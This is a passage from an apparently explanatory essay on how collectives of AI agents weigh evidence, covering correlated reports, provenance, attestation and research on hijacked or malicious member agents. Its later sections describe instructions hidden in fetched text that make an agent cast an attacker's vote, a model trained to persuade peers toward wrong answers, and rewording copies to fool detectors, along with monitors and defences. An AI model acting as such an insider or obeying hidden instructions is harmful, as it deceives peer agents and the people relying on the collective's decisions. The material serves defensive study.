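Processing a source can't create information about Θ that the source didn't contain. A second report on the same review can still be useful, because the first reader may have missed or misread something. The second report is an epistemic Sybil only if it adds nothing to the reports already in R.

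Bara also proved that the reports alone can't always reveal whether this has happened. Suppose the tool is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each reporter is right with probability p = 0.7. Two reports both call the tool safe. If the second is a copy of the first, the chance that the tool is safe is 0.700. If the reporters investigated independently, it is

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²) = 0.49/0.58 ≈ 0.845

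The reader sees the same two reports in both cases, so a fixed rule must give the same answer in both. The best compromise is about 0.772, which is off by 0.072 either way. Similar wording can suggest copying, but two independent investigators may write the same sentence, and a language model can reword a copy in seconds.

### Bara's experiment

Bara tested the effect with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read short memos about fictional companies and estimated each company's quarterly revenue from three figures. These figures added up to the true revenue plus a random error, to simulate an imperfect source. Bara combined the model's estimates into an interval that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. Coverage is the share of intervals that actually contain it.

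When Bara treated the estimates as independent, coverage fell from 0.940 with one report on a memo to 0.263 with 32 reports on the same memo. The extra reports made the interval much narrower without making the estimate much more accurate. A method that accounted for the shared memo kept coverage between 0.850 and 0.940.

Bara then kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos behind them. With one memo, coverage was 0.400 for the method that assumed independence and 0.860 for the one that allowed for shared sources. With 16 separate memos, it was 0.927 for both. The overconfidence therefore came from ignoring the shared source, not from having many reports.

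The model also tended to repeat its own mistakes when it read the same memo several times. Its errors had a correlation of 0.719, so about 72% of their variance was common to all the readings. Correcting for this as well brought coverage to between 0.940 and 0.953. Bara calls this correction exploratory because he decided to test it only after the simpler method fell short, though he estimated the correlation on separate data.

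The experiment used synthetic memos and tested one model on one kind of task. It is good evidence that repeated readings can cause severe overconfidence, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a real collective.

Another part of the experiment tested whether software could group reports by source from their wording. Changing only the wording of the explanations raised the number of groups the software found by 1.425 on average, while raising the true number of memos from one to four raised it by only 0.040. The second result is unsurprising because Bara had replaced the original explanations with template text that contained nothing specific to any memo. Bara describes this as a deliberately artificial stress test. It shows that rewording can fool such software, but not how well the software would do on ordinary reports.

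### Discounting reports from one source

If m reports share a source, the collective can multiply the weight of each by

κ = 1/[1 + ρ(m − 1)]

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of the reports. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) proposed this discount for combining evidence. The m reports together then count as mκ independent ones. For ten reports, the result depends heavily on ρ:

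| Correlation ρ | Weight of each report | Equivalent number of independent reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.33 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.81 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1 |

The two middle rows use values from Bara's experiment. If the reports shared only the memo's own error, ρ would be 0.33. The model's repeated reading errors raise it to about 0.81, so ten reports from this model were worth little more than one. (The figure of 0.719 is the correlation of the reading errors alone and should not go into the formula as ρ.)

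Wu doesn't claim that the discount is exact, and did not estimate ρ from data or test the rule for grouping reports. Bara showed that the discount is exact if the errors are normally distributed, with equal variances and equal correlations. The errors in his experiment included more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. A collective would also need questions with known answers to estimate ρ, and it may have few of these for new tools.

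The discount makes sense when the collective is trying to establish a fact, but it is harder to justify when a vote also expresses what members want. Ten owners who have read the same review still have ten separate interests in the decision, so giving them 2.5 votes between them would be unfair.

### Errors that models share

Agents can make the same mistake even if they have read different sources. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same answer when both were wrong. Agreement was higher for models with the same developer or architecture, and for more accurate models. A Google model and a Writer model agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although no public information connects the two models. These models are old, but since more accurate models agreed more often, there is little reason to expect newer models to err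 more independently.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures probably overstate how much the models' reasoning overlaps, because the study measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcomes were the same for all three models. Two forecasters who always gave answers near 50% would have highly correlated errors by this measure even if they had nothing else in common.

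Shared weaknesses may also make agents more likely to accept each other's mistakes. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt a source's errors more often when they already find the wrong answer plausible. A member that runs on the same model as its peer is more likely to find the peer's mistake plausible.

Attestation can help here, because a software measurement may show that 20 of the 30 members load the same model. But it can't identify the model if an agent calls one on an outside service, and knowing the model doesn't give the collective a value for ρ.

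### Records of where evidence came from

To apply the discount, the collective needs provenance, a record of which documents, data and earlier reports each report is based on. Members could attach a signed record to every report. The signature would show who listed the sources but not whether the list is accurate.

Giving independent evidence more weight would give members a reason to lie, since an agent that copied a report gains influence by hiding the copying. Even an honest provenance record can miss connections, because two datasets may come from the same population or two articles from the same unnamed informant. An operator can also create sources, for example by publishing ten web pages for members to find. Bara warns that evidence sources are open to Sybil attacks too, unless something limits who can create them. He does not solve the problem of how to reward truthful provenance.

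Accurate provenance information doesn't help if agents ignore it. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested language models on false claims about invented people, so the models could judge the claims only from the news reports supplied. Two locally run models accepted far more false claims when given three reports instead of one, and they ignored a note explaining that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. Gemini 2.5 Pro did take such information into account. Without a note, however, it accepted all 80 false claims when the three reports were worded differently, compared with 76% when they were identical, so an attacker could make copies more convincing by rewording them.

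The researchers supplied the provenance in that study, and it was always accurate. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that a claimed source can change how much weight a model gives a message even if the claim is unauthenticated. A collective should therefore probably apply the discount in its counting software instead of trusting each member to do so.

### Members that change after attestation

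A software measurement covers only the code an agent loaded, but a language model also acts on text that arrives later, such as a web page or another member's message. An attacker can hide instructions in that text. If the agent follows them, it uses its own valid key to cast the attacker's vote, and a new measurement of its program could still match the approved one. Otsuka and colleagues note that attestation can't verify that an agent's intent is legitimate.

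Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested a system that compares an agent's model, tools and standing instructions with approved versions before it handles a request. Without any defence, every attempt to swap the model succeeded, and models refused to follow altered instructions only 27% of the time. The attestation checks stopped both attacks every time. All the system's defences together raised the share of contained attacks from 43% to 84% across 14 scenarios. The attestation checks do not defend against instructions hidden in a request's data, which Nguyen and Husain treat as a separate problem.

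The tests ran in a simulation, where the check was an ordinary comparison inside one program, not a signed statement from hardware. The check ran once, when a request entered the system, and there was no further check on agents that the request reached later.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026), a study of AI agents on shared supercomputers, argues for continuous checks on what an agent does, because a hijacked agent keeps its genuine identity and permissions and so passes tests of both. The proposal assumes that the defender controls the task scheduler and can install monitoring software on every machine. In an open collective, no single defender controls all the machines, so members can monitor little more than one another's messages and votes.

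### One insider among four agents

*Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage one member can do through messages alone. Three honest agents and one insider discussed multiple-choice questions for three rounds. The honest agents ran on Qwen3.5-9B. The insider ran on a smaller model that the researchers had trained to persuade, and it argued for a wrong answer chosen in advance. The researchers used 400 test questions and ran each debate three times.

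The honest agents' accuracy fell from 68.9% without an attack to 25.4% with the insider, compared with 42.8% under the strongest earlier attack. In one debate, an honest agent that had correctly added 1, 2, 3 and 4 to get 10 changed its answer to 12 after the insider confidently gave the wrong sum. In a second task, where the honest agents had ten rounds to agree on a position along a line, their success rate fell from 45.8% to 14.0%.

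The debate's majority vote counted only the honest agents' final answers, so the insider already had zero weight. The majority was still right only 25.6% of the time, compared with 69.1% without an attack. All three honest agents could have passed attestation, because nobody had changed their software.

Some features of the study favoured the insider. One of the three honest agents had instructions to be extremely suggestible, and the insider had access to all three agents' instructions and had trained on a model that imitated those agents. However, the attack also worked on four other sets of questions, cutting accuracy by 38 to 53 percentage points. In the position task, its effect varied between models, and it did not reduce agreement when the insider could communicate with only one other agent.

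Unlike a hijacked member, which starts out honest, the insider was malicious from the start. The study also included an untrained insider with the same malicious instructions, which is closer to an agent hijacked by a message. It reduced accuracy only to 61.0%. A collective that approved specific models could therefore keep out the specially trained insider and face a much weaker one. But this works only if the approved agent writes its own messages. If its software lets the owner supply text, the owner can run the trained model elsewhere and have the attested agent pass on its arguments.

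### Detecting and resisting an insider

Ju and colleagues used another language model as a monitor, giving it the full transcript of each debate to identify any insider. It flagged the right agent in 13.0% of attacked debates, but it also flagged an agent in 20.5% of debates where all four were honest. If one debate in ten had an insider, at least 93% of its flags would be false, so suspending the members it flagged would mostly punish honest agents. The same monitor caught the strongest earlier attacker in 58.7% of debates, so a good result against a known attack is weak evidence that a monitor will catch a new one.

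The researchers also tested three filters, which hide some messages from the honest agents, and a method of training those agents to resist persuasion.

| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy with the insider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| Hide the dissenting answer with the least support | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| Hide a reply that a checking model rates below the reader's own | 68.3% | 36.8% |
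| Hide agents that are less confident than the reader | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| Train the honest agents on attacked debates | 71.3% | 68.8% |

The researchers collected several replies from the honest model to each attacked debate, then trained the model to prefer replies that matched the answer the same agent had given when there was no insider. The trained agents also resisted the strongest earlier attack, with 68.1% accuracy. Their slightly higher score without an attack suggests that they had not become too stubborn to benefit from discussion.

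This is the most promising of the defences, but Ju and colleagues did not retrain the insider against any of them. An attacker that could practise against the hardened agents might find new arguments that work. They also did not test either groups with several coordinated insiders or agents that can look things up.

Since the training changes the model itself, attestation could confirm that a member has loaded the hardened version. But if the collective required all 30 members to run that version, they would be more likely to make the same errors, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right.
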